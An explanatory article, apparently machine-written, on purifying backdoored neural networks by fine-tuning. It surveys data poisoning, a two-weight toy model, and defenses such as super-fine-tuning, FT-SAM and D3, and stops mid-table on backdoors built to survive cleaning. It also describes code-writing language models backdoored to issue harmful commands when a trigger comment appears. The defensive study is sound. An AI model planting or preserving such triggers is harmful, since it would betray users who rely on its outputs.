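# Aggressive and restrained fine-tuning for removing backdoors from neural networks

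## Backdoored checkpoints and what one fine-tuning step does to them

A backdoor is a behavior hidden in a neural network that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a patch of pixels or a rare word. The network works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) built an early example, a street-sign classifier that classified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a special sticker on them. Its accuracy on clean images fell by less than 1%.

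The usual way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the examples (the poisoning rate) and changes their labels to a class they choose. A network trained on the mixture learns both the task and the trigger. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Li, Koren and colleagues, 2021) found that a poisoning rate of 0.5%, or 250 images, was enough for four of six attacks to succeed almost every time.

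Instead of training a large network from scratch, many people download a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on their own examples, called the tuning data. A backdoor can survive fine-tuning. When Gu and colleagues retrained a backdoored classifier of American traffic signs to recognize Swedish ones, the new classifier still did 25% worse on average when the trigger was in the picture.

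Purification means changing a suspect model's weights so that the trigger no longer works while the model stays useful. *BackdoorBench* (2024), a benchmark that runs many attacks against many defenses, measures this by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the attacker's class, and by clean accuracy, the accuracy on inputs without a trigger. A good purification brings the ASR close to zero and barely lowers clean accuracy. The benchmark also reports how often the model gives triggered inputs their true class. That figure can stay low after the ASR has fallen, since a model with a hundred classes can still choose one of the other wrong classes.

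Most of the methods treat a classifier as two parts. The feature extractor, which is all layers but the last, turns an input $x$ into a list of numbers called features. The head, which is the last layer, turns the features into class scores. *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2023) writes these scores as $w^{\top}\phi(\theta; x)$, where $\theta$ is the weights of the feature extractor and $w$ is the weights of the head.

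Fine-tuning takes little compute and works with almost any architecture, so it is an attractive way to deal with backdoors, but researchers give opposite advice on how to do it. Aggressive fine-tuning moves the weights or the features far from their values in the checkpoint. For example, Min and colleagues' feature shift tuning re-initializes the head and then pushes it away from its old values. Restrained fine-tuning keeps the number of epochs (passes through the data), the learning rate or the number of trainable parameters small, so that the model learns the task but stops before it learns the trigger. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022) call this state moderate fitting in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*.

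### Two places where the poison can be

The advice differs largely because the starting points differ. In Min and colleagues' setting, the defender receives a backdoored network and has a small set of clean examples for tuning it, 2% of the original training set in the CIFAR-10 experiments. Zhu and colleagues start from a clean checkpoint, the pre-trained language model RoBERTa, which the victim fine-tunes on a downloaded dataset where an attacker has planted triggered examples. The *BackdoorBench* software divides defenses the same way, with one module that takes a poisoned dataset as input and another that takes a backdoored model and a few clean samples.

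Fine-tuning has to remove the backdoor already present in a poisoned checkpoint, but if the tuning data is poisoned, fine-tuning itself would create the backdoor. The same amount of training is therefore unlikely to suit both cases.

### A model with two weights

A model small enough to solve by hand makes the difference precise. Let the score of an input be

$$z = a x + b t.$$

Here $x$ is the true signal, which is $+1$ or $-1$ and equals the correct label, and $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is absent. A positive score $z$ means class $+1$, which is the attacker's target class. The weight $a$ encodes the task and $b$ encodes the backdoor. The loss for an example with label $y$ is logistic, $\log(1+e^{-yz})$, so it is small when $z$ is large in magnitude and has the same sign as $y$.

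A poisoned checkpoint with $a = 2$ and $b = 5$ gives clean inputs a score of $+2$ or $-2$ and classifies them all correctly, with 88% confidence. Every input of class $-1$ that carries the trigger gets a score of $-2 + 5 = 3$, so the model puts it in class $+1$ with 95% confidence.

Each step of fine-tuning on clean data computes the gradient of the loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way by an amount proportional to the learning rate $\eta$. Every clean example has $t = 0$, so its loss is $\log(1+e^{-a})$ whatever its class. This loss does not depend on $b$, so the gradient on $b$ is exactly zero and $b$ stays the same at any learning rate. Only $a$ changes, and it increases by $\eta/(1+e^{a})$ per step.

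Clean tuning can therefore defeat this backdoor in one way only, by raising $a$ above 5 so that the true signal outweighs the trigger. Write $s$ for the learning rate times the number of steps. For small steps,

$$\frac{da}{ds} = \frac{1}{1+e^{a}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad (1+e^{a})\,da = ds,$$

and the quantity $a + e^{a}$ grows by exactly $s$. Going from $a = 2$ to $a = 5$ takes

$$s = (5 + e^5) - (2 + e^2) = 3 + e^5 - e^2 \approx 144.$$

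That is 1,440 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, or 14,400 steps at 0.01. Progress is slow because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident: it is 0.119 at $a = 2$ and 0.0067 at $a = 5$. A stronger backdoor requires many more steps, since the required product of learning rate and step count grows like $e^{b}$. Raising $b$ from 5 to 7 increases that product from about 144 to about 1,094.

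Several of the baseline runs of Min and colleagues on CIFAR-10 use 1,000 images, batches of 128 and 100 epochs at a starting rate of 0.01. That is about 800 steps, and multiplying steps by rate gives 8, which in the toy would lift $a$ from 2 to only 2.7. Momentum, an optimizer setting that accumulates past gradients, multiplies the effective rate by about ten at its common value of 0.9, but even a product of 80 would lift $a$ only to 4.4. The toy's numbers do not carry over directly to a network with millions of weights, but they show how a tuning run can look thorough, improve the clean loss throughout and still leave the trigger working.

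The difficulty is general. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) points out that ordinary fine-tuning minimizes only the clean loss, which is not the objective a defender would choose if the trigger were known. What one clean step does to a backdoor in any network follows from a first-order approximation in Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. Let $L_{bd}$ be the backdoor loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's output, and let $G_{bd}$ and $G_{cl}$ be the gradients of the backdoor loss and the clean loss. After one clean step from weights $\theta$ to weights $\theta'$,

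$$L_{bd}(\theta') \approx L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd}^{\top} G_{cl}.$$

If the gradients of the clean loss and the backdoor loss point in opposing directions, their inner product is negative, so a small step of clean training raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If the gradients are at right angles, the step has almost no effect on the backdoor. If they point in similar directions, the step strengthens it.

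In the toy example, with the weights in the order $(a, b)$, the clean gradient at the start is $(-0.119,\ 0)$ and the backdoor gradient is $(0.047,\ -0.047)$. Their dot product is $-0.0057$, so a step on the clean loss at learning rate 0.1 raises the backdoor loss by about 0.0006, from 0.0486. The increase comes entirely from the change in $a$, because the clean gradient is zero for $b$.

### The same model on poisoned data

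Start again with $a = b = 0$, so that the model knows neither the task nor the trigger, and let 1% of the tuning data carry poison: examples with $x = -1$, $t = 1$ and the false label $+1$. Now $b$ does receive a gradient:

$$\frac{da}{ds} = \frac{0.99}{1+e^{a}} - \frac{0.01}{1+e^{\,b-a}}, \qquad \frac{db}{ds} = \frac{0.01}{1+e^{\,b-a}}.$$

At the first step, $a$ grows about a hundred times as fast as $b$ because about a hundred times as many examples contribute to its gradient. Numerical integration gives the following trajectory.

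| Learning rate × steps | $a$ (task) | $b$ (trigger) | Score of a triggered input of class −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.0 | 0.2 | −2.8 |
| 100 | 4.1 | 0.9 | −3.2 |
| 300 | 4.6 | 2.8 | −1.8 |
| 630 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 5.5 | 6.4 | +0.9 |

When the product of learning rate and steps reaches 25, the model classifies clean inputs with 95% confidence and the trigger has almost no effect. After that the task weight $a$ nearly stalls, because the clean examples barely change it and the poisoned ones, which pair $x = -1$ with the label $+1$, push $a$ down as hard as they push the trigger weight $b$ up. $b$ climbs at a nearly steady 0.01 per unit of the product and overtakes $a$ near 630, after which the backdoor fires. At a learning rate of 0.1, the classifier is still sound after 250 steps but is backdoored past 6,300, with slightly higher confidence on clean inputs.

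So the same product should be large when the poison is in the checkpoint and small when it is in the data. The exact thresholds mean little because they depend on the values chosen for $b$ and the poisoning rate. A product of 200 would satisfy both examples, but with 10% of the data poisoned, $b$ overtakes $a$ at a product near 40.

Using the product of learning rate and steps is also a simplification, though a common one. Zhu and colleagues treat a larger learning rate with fewer epochs as approximately equivalent to a smaller rate with more epochs. This equivalence can fail in real networks, where one large step may move the weights somewhere that many small steps would not.

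The order of learning is the weakest part of the toy, which learns the task before the backdoor even when 10% of the data is poisoned. Li and colleagues saw the opposite when they trained an image network from scratch on CIFAR-10 at the same poisoning rate. Across nine attacks, the loss on triggered examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on triggered examples was almost zero after two epochs. The poisoning rate alone therefore cannot explain the difference.

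A more likely reason is that a fixed patch is easier to detect than a cat or a truck, whereas the toy model gives the two signals equal strength. If the trigger has the value $t = 10$, its contribution to the score grows a hundred times as fast, which is enough to cancel a poisoning rate of 1%. Zhu and colleagues noticed the conflict with their own results and offered a similar explanation, which is that their networks were pre-trained, already had features suited to the task, and were trained with a low learning rate. This fits the toy model, because pre-training in effect makes the true signal easy to read. It also means that restraint depends on a good starting checkpoint, so a user who trains from random weights cannot count on the network learning the task before the backdoor.

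### Neurons that clean inputs do not activate

The toy model handles the trigger with one weight that plays no part in the clean task. Early work argued that real networks come close to this. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) studied image and speech networks built from rectified linear units, neurons that output zero whenever their input is negative. It found that backdoored networks contained neurons that were dormant on clean inputs and active on triggered ones.

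Such a neuron gets no gradient from clean data. The gradient on its outgoing weights is proportional to its output, which is zero, and the gradient on its incoming weights is zero because its output is flat wherever its input is negative. Clean fine-tuning therefore leaves the neuron and its weights as the attacker set them, just as it leaves $b$ at 5.

They proposed deleting the neurons least active on clean inputs and then fine-tuning what remained. Pruning alone sharply reduced the ASR once they had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active, while clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. This is good evidence that those backdoors depended on neurons that the task barely needed.

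If all trigger neurons were fully dormant, though, clean fine-tuning could weaken a backdoor only by strengthening the main task. Liu and colleagues tested fine-tuning alone on three backdoors. They also built a second version of each, designed to resist pruning, in which the trigger and the task used the same neurons. The table gives the ASR in percent. For the traffic signs, any wrong class counts as a success.

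| Network | Ordinary backdoor, before | After clean fine-tuning | Shared-neuron backdoor, before | After clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 100.0 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 0.0 |
| Speech recognition | 77.0 | 43.5 | 78.0 | 52.0 |
| Traffic signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 89.9 | 41.9 |

In the traffic-sign network, fine-tuning hardly affected the ordinary backdoor but more than halved the one that shares neurons with the task, as the argument predicts. The speech network did not fit the prediction, since the backdoor with shared neurons survived slightly better than the ordinary one. In the face network, plain fine-tuning removed the ordinary backdoor completely and left clean accuracy unchanged at 97.8%. Something about that network caused fine-tuning to change the weights the trigger depended on.

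Weight decay is an obvious suspect. Many training recipes shrink every weight by a small fraction at each step whether or not it receives a gradient, so even a dormant $b$ would fade in time. The fraction is the learning rate times the decay coefficient. With a rate of 0.01 and a common coefficient of $5 \times 10^{-4}$, a thousand steps leave

$$(1 - 0.01 \times 0.0005)^{1000} \approx 0.995$$

of the weight. That is 99.5%, so $b$ goes from 5 to 4.975. Halving it would take about 139,000 steps. Momentum of 0.9 speeds up the decay roughly tenfold, and even then 95% of $b$ is left after a thousand steps. Ordinary weight decay is far too weak to explain a backdoor that disappears in a short tuning run.

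The remaining possibility is that the trigger and the task overlap. The trigger's neurons may still be slightly active on clean inputs, and the layers below them serve both purposes. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how active they are, using four standard attacks on networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each attack, it identifies the eight channels (groups of neurons that apply the same filter across an image) that contributed most to the attacker's class on triggered images, then ranks them against ordinary channels by their contribution on 20,000 random clean images. All four sets ranked low, from about the 22nd percentile for Blend, which mixes a faint second picture into the image, down to the 1st for WaNet, which warps the image slightly. The inactive-neuron argument, made eight years earlier,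 is thus roughly right as a description of these much larger networks too.

In the same experiments, channel activity on clean images poorly predicted which backdoors survived. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on 1% of the clean data. WaNet, whose channels were the least active, should have been the hardest to remove by that measure, yet its ASR fell from nearly 100% to zero. The ASR of Blend, whose channels were the most active of the four, stayed at 99.9%. The patch trigger from *BadNets* fell to 0.7%, but clean accuracy in that run dropped from 76% to 52%, a loss few users would accept. Four attacks are too few to establish a rule, but they are enough to show that a channel's activity on clean images does not determine what fine-tuning will do to the backdoor. A weight can matter to the trigger and receive a gradient from clean data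 without belonging to any of the top eight channels.

Given the first-order equation, the angle between the two gradients is a more direct measurement. Zhan and colleagues measured it in three language models trained to write software, each with a backdoor that made it issue a harmful command when a certain comment appeared in the code. Before any clean fine-tuning, they computed the component of the clean gradient along the backdoor gradient, $G_{bd}^{\top}G_{cl}/\lVert G_{bd}\rVert$, and found it negative in all three models. Clean steps should therefore weaken the backdoor, and after 3,000 updates on clean examples the ASR had fallen from 100% to 20% or less.

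| Model size (parameters) | Clean gradient along the backdoor gradient | ASR after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7 billion | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30 billion | −0.135 | 7% |

Less of the backdoor survived in models whose gradients were more opposed. With only three models, this could be chance. The 7-billion-parameter model also started with the strongest backdoor, which would be enough to explain why more of it survived.

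A negative value shows that some weights affect both losses, but not which ones. In the toy example, the same quantity is negative even though $b$ never moves, because $a$ enters both losses. A real network can lose its backdoor because the task grows strong enough to override the trigger or because the clean gradient damages the weights that recognize the trigger. In both cases, the change in a single step is proportional to the learning rate, and the learning rate also affects whether backdoors survive in real text classifiers. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reports that earlier attacks on pre-trained language models stopped working when the user fine-tuned at a rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$, above the $2 \times 10^{-5}$ at which the attacker had planted the backdoor.

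## Larger learning rates and larger weight changes

Early evidence that the learning rate affects whether a backdoor survives came from research on using backdoors as watermarks. A company that sells a trained network may later need to prove that someone else's network is a copy of it. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) proposed using a backdoor as the proof. A thief who wants to erase this watermark has the same problem as a user with a poisoned checkpoint, because both need to remove a backdoor. The researchers trained image classifiers on the usual data plus 100 abstract pictures, each with a random label. The watermarked networks gave all 100 pictures their assigned labels, while an unmarked network did so for only 7% of them on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes.

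Adi and colleagues tried to erase their own watermarks in four ways. They updated either the last layer or all layers, starting with either the existing last layer or a randomly initialized one. When the trigger pictures had been in the training data from the start, all four methods left the watermark nearly intact. Watermarks added later, to a finished network, were weaker, and updating all layers with a random last layer greatly reduced one of them on CIFAR-100. Much of the watermark also survived a change of task. After 20 more epochs on STL-10, a small set of larger photographs, a CIFAR-10 network still gave 72% of the trigger pictures their assigned labels once the researchers restored its original last layer.

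All this fine-tuning used the final learning rate of the original training, 0.001, which was a hundredth of the starting rate. In *REFIT*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) suspected that this was too low to move the weights. They repeated the watermarking and fine-tuned all layers on 20% of the labeled data, starting at a rate of 0.00001 and doubling it every 20 epochs. The network's behavior hardly changed at rates near or below 0.001. It changed noticeably near 0.005, and the watermark disappeared only at a still higher rate.

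Each doubling of the learning rate first lowered accuracy on ordinary images, which then recovered over the next 20 epochs, while accuracy on the watermark pictures kept falling. Large steps damage everything the network has learned, but the tuning data contains only ordinary images, so further training restores accuracy only on those. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a high learning rate from that of a large total amount of training, because the network had already trained at all the lower rates before each increase.

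The REFIT schedule starts at a learning rate high enough to lower accuracy visibly in the first few steps, usually about 0.05, and multiplies it by 0.9 every 500 steps. Over 10,000 steps, or 20 epochs on all of CIFAR-10 in batches of 100, the learning rates sum to about 220, compared with 10 at a constant rate of 0.001. With 80% of the CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 training set, this schedule lowered accuracy on all four kinds of watermark to the level of unmarked networks and slightly raised clean accuracy. Earlier fine-tuning recipes had left watermark accuracy above 95%.

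With less data, the task recovers less completely. Chen and colleagues tried two remedies. One was elastic weight consolidation, which adds a penalty for moving the weights that matter most to the task:

$$L(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2.$$

Here $\theta^{*}$ is the starting weights, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$ measures how strongly weight $i$ affects the network's output on clean data. The other remedy was to add unlabeled images from other sources and label them with the watermarked network. These images do not contain the watermark, so their labels carry mostly information about the task. The table gives clean accuracy in percent for a watermark with the word "TEST" over the image, with 20% of the labeled data available.

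| Dataset | Before removal | Schedule alone | With weight penalty | With unlabeled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.2 | 92.1 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.8 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| ImageNet, shrunken, 500 classes | 60.3 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 58.1 |

In the two-weight model, such a penalty would slow removal, because it holds the task weight $a$ near its old value and leaves the trigger weight $b$ free. Real networks still lost their watermarks under the penalty. This suggests that large steps damage the weights that store the hidden behavior, and do not only strengthen the task until it overrides that behavior.

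The schedule also made pruning unnecessary. When Chen and colleagues ran Fine-Pruning with their learning rates, it performed about as well as fine-tuning alone. On 20% of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 91.1% with pruning and 90.8% without.

### Super-fine-tuning

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, reached a similar conclusion for malicious backdoors. They first compared constant learning rates. At 0.0001, the ASR was still high after 100 epochs. At 0.001, it fell gradually over the 100 epochs. At 0.1, the backdoor was gone within one epoch, but clean accuracy also dropped. One epoch at 0.1 and 100 epochs at 0.001 have the same product of learning rate and steps, so the results fit the assumption that the effect depends mainly on this product. If so, the main benefit of the high rate is that it saves time.

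Their method, super-fine-tuning, alternates high and low rates so that the high ones break the backdoor and the low ones restore the task. It updates all layers and works as follows:

1. Raise the learning rate linearly from 0.0003 to 0.1 over a number of steps, then bring it back down to 0.0003.
2. Repeat this cycle for about ten epochs.
3. Lower the peak to 0.001 and keep cycling between 0.0003 and 0.001 for the remaining epochs.

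They tested it in three scenarios, with ordinary fine-tuning at the original training rate for comparison.

In the encoder scenario, the user downloads a feature extractor and trains a new classifier on top of it. The BadEncoder attack plants the backdoor in the extractor and relies on the user to leave the extractor frozen. With an extractor trained on CIFAR-10 and a classifier trained on STL-10, the ASR was 99.8% when the extractor stayed frozen. One epoch of ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model was enough to reduce it to 12.7%.

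In the transfer scenario, the user downloads a complete classifier, replaces its head and fine-tunes it for a new task. The old target class no longer exists, so the researchers measured the share of triggered images that ended up in the same new class. In a network transferred from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 with the patch trigger from *BadNets*, 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning lowered this share from 94.5% to 22.1%. Super-fine-tuning lowered it to 9.6% within three epochs, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

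The standalone scenario, where the user keeps the same task and head, was the hardest. Ordinary fine-tuning left the ASR of Blended on CIFAR-10 at 97.8% after 100 epochs. Super-fine-tuning lowered it from 99.7% to about 8%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. An ASR of 8% is close to chance, since a clean ten-class model also assigns about one image in ten to any given class. Across five attacks and three datasets, super-fine-tuning always lowered the ASR substantially.

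It also took 0.147 GPU hours on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.997 for Neural Cleanse, a defense that searches for a possible trigger in every class.

These results come from conditions that favor the defender. All the attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, and ordinary fine-tuning becomes less reliable at lower poisoning rates. By default, the defender also had a clean copy of the entire training set. A user with 50,000 clean labeled images could train a new network and would have little need for the poisoned checkpoint.

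Sha and colleagues varied the amount of clean data. Super-fine-tuning still reduced the ASR of Blended on CIFAR-10 to 4.4% with 20% of the clean data, but with 10% the ASR stayed at 95.4%. Raising the peak learning rate from 0.1 to 0.3 fixed this, but clean accuracy fell from 91.9% to 88.1%. On CIFAR-100, the same increase reduced the ASR of Blended from 98.8% to 0.4%.

The failure at 10% may be due more to too few steps than to too few examples, since an epoch on a tenth of the data has a tenth as many steps. If the high-rate phase always lasted ten epochs, with batches of 256 and an average learning rate of half the peak, the product of learning rate and steps would be as follows.

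| Clean data | Peak rate | Rate × steps in the first phase | Blended removed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 98 | yes |
| 20% | 0.1 | 20 | yes |
| 10% | 0.1 | 10 | no |
| 10% | 0.3 | 29 | yes |

All the successes lie above the one failure. If this explanation is right, a defender with little data could also train for more epochs at a peak learning rate of 0.1, although repeating a small dataset for longer risks overfitting.

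Finally, they tested how easily an attacker could put the same backdoor back. The attacker knew the original trigger and training procedure and retrained the cleaned model on newly poisoned data. With 10% of the data poisoned, the *BadNets* backdoor returned to an ASR of 93.5% within two epochs, whereas a model that had never had the backdoor needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. With 1% poisoned, the model with no earlier backdoor took 15 epochs to reach 81.9%, while models cleaned by the defenses passed that level in three to six.

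Some trace of the backdoor therefore seems to remain after cleaning. A stronger comparison would use a never-poisoned model that had also gone through super-fine-tuning, because the large steps themselves may make a network learn faster. Anti-Backdoor Learning, which tries to isolate and unlearn poisoned examples, did worse in this respect. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the ASR after three epochs was 76.3% on models cleaned with Anti-Backdoor Learning, but only 2.3% on models cleaned with super-fine-tuning.

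### Fine-tuning with sharpness-aware minimization

A high learning rate enlarges every step in the same proportion. Zhu, Wei and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), looked for a way to enlarge mainly the changes that affect the backdoor. They first found that 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 data reduced the ASR of Blended only from 97.7% to 82.2%. They then compared the weight norms (the overall size of each neuron's weights) of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer before and after tuning, and found that they had barely changed. As in the two-weight model, the clean loss had almost no gradient left to move the weights.

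They also measured how much adding the trigger to an image changes each neuron's output. In all ten attacks they tried, the neurons that responded most to the trigger tended to have the largest weight norms. A defender doesn't have the trigger needed for this measurement, but can compute weight norms without it. They therefore planned to disturb the large weights more than the small ones.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an existing training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small disturbance. The fine-tuning version, FT-SAM, solves

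$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon\rVert_2 \le \rho}\ L(w+\epsilon),$$

where $L$ is the loss on clean data, $\epsilon$ is a disturbance of the weights, $\rho$ is its permitted size and $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the absolute values of the weights. Because of $T_w$, the limit applies to relative changes, so a large weight may move further than a small one. Each training step has three parts:

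1. Compute the gradient $g$ of the clean loss at the current weights $w$ on a batch of clean images.
2. Compute the disturbance that raises the loss most, to a first approximation: $\epsilon = \rho\, T_w^2 g / \lVert T_w g\rVert_2$.
3. Compute the gradient again at $w + \epsilon$ and apply it to the original weights, $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w+\epsilon)$.

The two-weight model shows what this achieves. At $a = 2$ and $b = 5$, the clean gradient is $(-0.119,\ 0)$. With $\rho = 2$, the disturbance is $(-4,\ 0)$, so FT-SAM computes its second gradient at $a = -2$, where the model gets every clean input wrong. The gradient there has a magnitude of 0.881, more than seven times as large. In general the disturbance moves $a$ to $-a$, which gives

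$$\frac{da}{ds} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}, \qquad s = 3 + e^{-2} - e^{-5} \approx 3.1$$

for the journey from $a = 2$ to $a = 5$, against about 144 for ordinary fine-tuning.

The toy example exaggerates the gain because it puts the whole disturbance on one weight. PreAct-ResNet18, the image network in these experiments, has about 11 million weights. If the disturbance spreads evenly over them, each weight can typically change by only 0.06% of its value at $\rho = 2$. Still, the researchers measured much larger gradients with FT-SAM than with ordinary fine-tuning, as the calculation predicts.

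In the toy example, even FT-SAM never moves $b$. In the real networks, however, weight norms shrank most in the neurons that responded most to the trigger. Clean images must therefore have produced some gradient for those neurons, either at the current weights or at the perturbed weights, where a dormant neuron may become active.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues tested ten attacks, each at a 10% poisoning rate, with 5% of the clean data. They ran FT-SAM and ordinary fine-tuning for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01 on both datasets below. The figures are average percentages. The ASR excludes images that already belong to the target class, so chance no longer adds about ten points to it.

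| | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR | Tiny ImageNet, clean accuracy | Tiny ImageNet, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 91.2 | 95.7 | 56.4 | 89.6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.8 | 38.8 | 55.8 | 41.8 |
| FT-SAM | 92.1 | 2.5 | 52.2 | 1.2 |

Since both methods used the same rate and number of epochs, the difference comes from where FT-SAM computes its gradient. The gain came with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, where the results cover eight of the ten attacks and used a larger $\rho$ of 8, accuracy fell by about four points.

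FT-SAM also needs little data. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 images, it kept the ASR of all ten attacks below 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning was weaker and more erratic. Against the Trojan attack, it left an ASR of 99.7% with 1% of the data, 35.5% with 5% and 99.6% with 10%. More clean data evidently does not guarantee a better result when nothing in the training method specifically favors removing the backdoor.

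### Maximizing the distance from the checkpoint

Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3) makes the size of the weight change an explicit goal. The argument for it in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, whose conference version appeared in 2025, starts from an experiment with four attacks. The team fine-tuned each backdoored network on all the available clean data, then drew a straight line in weight space from the old weights $\theta_{init}$ through the new ones $\theta_{ft}$:

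$$\theta_t = \theta_{init} + t\,(\theta_{ft} - \theta_{init}).$$

At $t = 0$ the network is the poisoned checkpoint, at $t = 1$ it is the fine-tuned model, and values up to 2 continue in the same direction. Between 0 and 1, the clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except *BadNets*. Beyond 1, the backdoor loss rose sharply and the ASR fell, with little effect on the clean loss, so fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but not far enough.

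A second-order approximation offers a partial explanation. If the checkpoint is a local minimum of the backdoor loss, the gradient of that loss is zero there, and

$$L_{bd}(\theta_t) - L_{bd}(\theta_{init}) \approx \frac{t^2}{2}\,(\theta_{ft}-\theta_{init})^{\top} H\, (\theta_{ft}-\theta_{init}),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the backdoor loss. At a minimum the right-hand side cannot be negative, so doubling the distance quadruples the rise in the backdoor loss. The rise can be zero, however, if the loss surface is flat in the chosen direction. The premise is also only approximate: the gradients that Zhan and colleagues measured in their code-writing models were not zero.

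D3 therefore looks for weights as far as possible from the checkpoint, subject to a limit on the clean loss. In practice it minimizes

$$-\lVert\theta_s - \theta_{init,s}\rVert + \lambda \max\bigl(0,\ L_{cl}(\theta) - \varepsilon\bigr).$$

The subscript $s$ marks the weights included in the distance, which are those of the linear layers. In PreAct-ResNet18, the only linear layer is the head. $L_{cl}$ is the clean loss, and the default settings are $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 10$. While the clean loss is below 0.1, which corresponds to a confidence of about 90% in the right class, the objective only pushes the head away from its old weights. When the loss exceeds 0.1, the penalty also pulls the whole network back towards good performance on clean images.

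Without a further constraint, the optimizer could simply multiply the head's weights by a large number. That would increase the distance without changing which class has the highest score. After each step, D3 therefore rescales the head to keep its norm under control. If the norm stays at its original value $R$, and $\varphi$ is the angle between the old and new weight vectors, then

$$\lVert\theta_s - \theta_{init,s}\rVert^2 = 2R^2(1-\cos\varphi).$$

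Maximizing the distance then means rotating the head away from its old direction, and the features have to change to suit the new head. The gradient of the clean loss shrinks as the model becomes more confident, but the gradient of the distance has length one whenever the head differs from its initial value. This removes the cause of the slow progress in the two-weight model, although nothing in the objective identifies the trigger.

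The distance term applies only to the head, as a precaution against overfitting. If every layer moved far from the checkpoint, the network could lose what it learned from the full training set and fit only the few thousand tuning images.

*Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* compares D3 with ordinary fine-tuning and FT-SAM on CIFAR-10, with a 10% poisoning rate and 5% of the clean data. The attacks include three with hard-to-see triggers that cover the whole image (a low-frequency pattern, a sine wave and a sample-specific pattern), and Input-aware, which uses a generator to make a different trigger for each image. The table gives the ASR in percent, with average clean accuracy in the last row.

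| Attack | Ordinary fine-tuning | FT-SAM | D3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Blended | 96.1 | 11.6 | 0.2 |
| WaNet | 17.1 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Low-frequency | 78.4 | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| Input-aware | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Sine wave | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Sample-specific | 74.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Average ASR | 38.9 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Average clean accuracy | 92.1 | 92.5 | 91.9 |

FT-SAM still works well in this retest, and D3's advantage over it is small except against Blended. Shaokui Wei is an author of both papers, so the retest is not fully independent, but it is also less likely to have used FT-SAM incorrectly.

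Ordinary fine-tuning again gives inconsistent results. It reduced Input-aware to 1.7% in this comparison, but Zhu, Wei and colleagues found 65.9% for the same attack and network with the same share of clean data. In the straight-line experiment, the backdoor loss of Input-aware also stayed low after fine-tuning on all the clean data. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that ordinary fine-tuning will work on another copy of the same attack.

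D3 also worked with less data. With 500 clean images, the ASR stayed below 3% for the three attacks tested, while clean accuracy fell by up to about three points. Using 2,500 synthetic images instead of real ones made almost no difference. The main risk is setting $\lambda$ too high, because a heavier penalty on the clean loss keeps the model close to its original weights. Raising $\lambda$ from the default of 10 to 40 increased the ASR of Blended from 0.2% to 23.4%. A defender who does not know the trigger would see only that clean accuracy was slightly higher, at 92.8% instead of 92.3%, and might choose the worse setting.

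### Backdoors built to withstand fine-tuning

An attacker who expects this kind of cleaning can prepare for it. The second-order formula suggests that moving a given distance raises the backdoor loss less if that loss is flat around the checkpoint. The attacker can make it flat by applying SAM, the technique behind FT-SAM, during the original training. The 2025 paper tests this with increasing disturbance sizes, which widen the flat region around the backdoor. The table gives the ASR in percent at the smallest and largest sizes, and includes Min and colleagues' feature shift tuning.

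| Defense | BadNets, size 1 | BadNets, size 3 | Blended, size 1 | Blended, size 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.4 | 95.6 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
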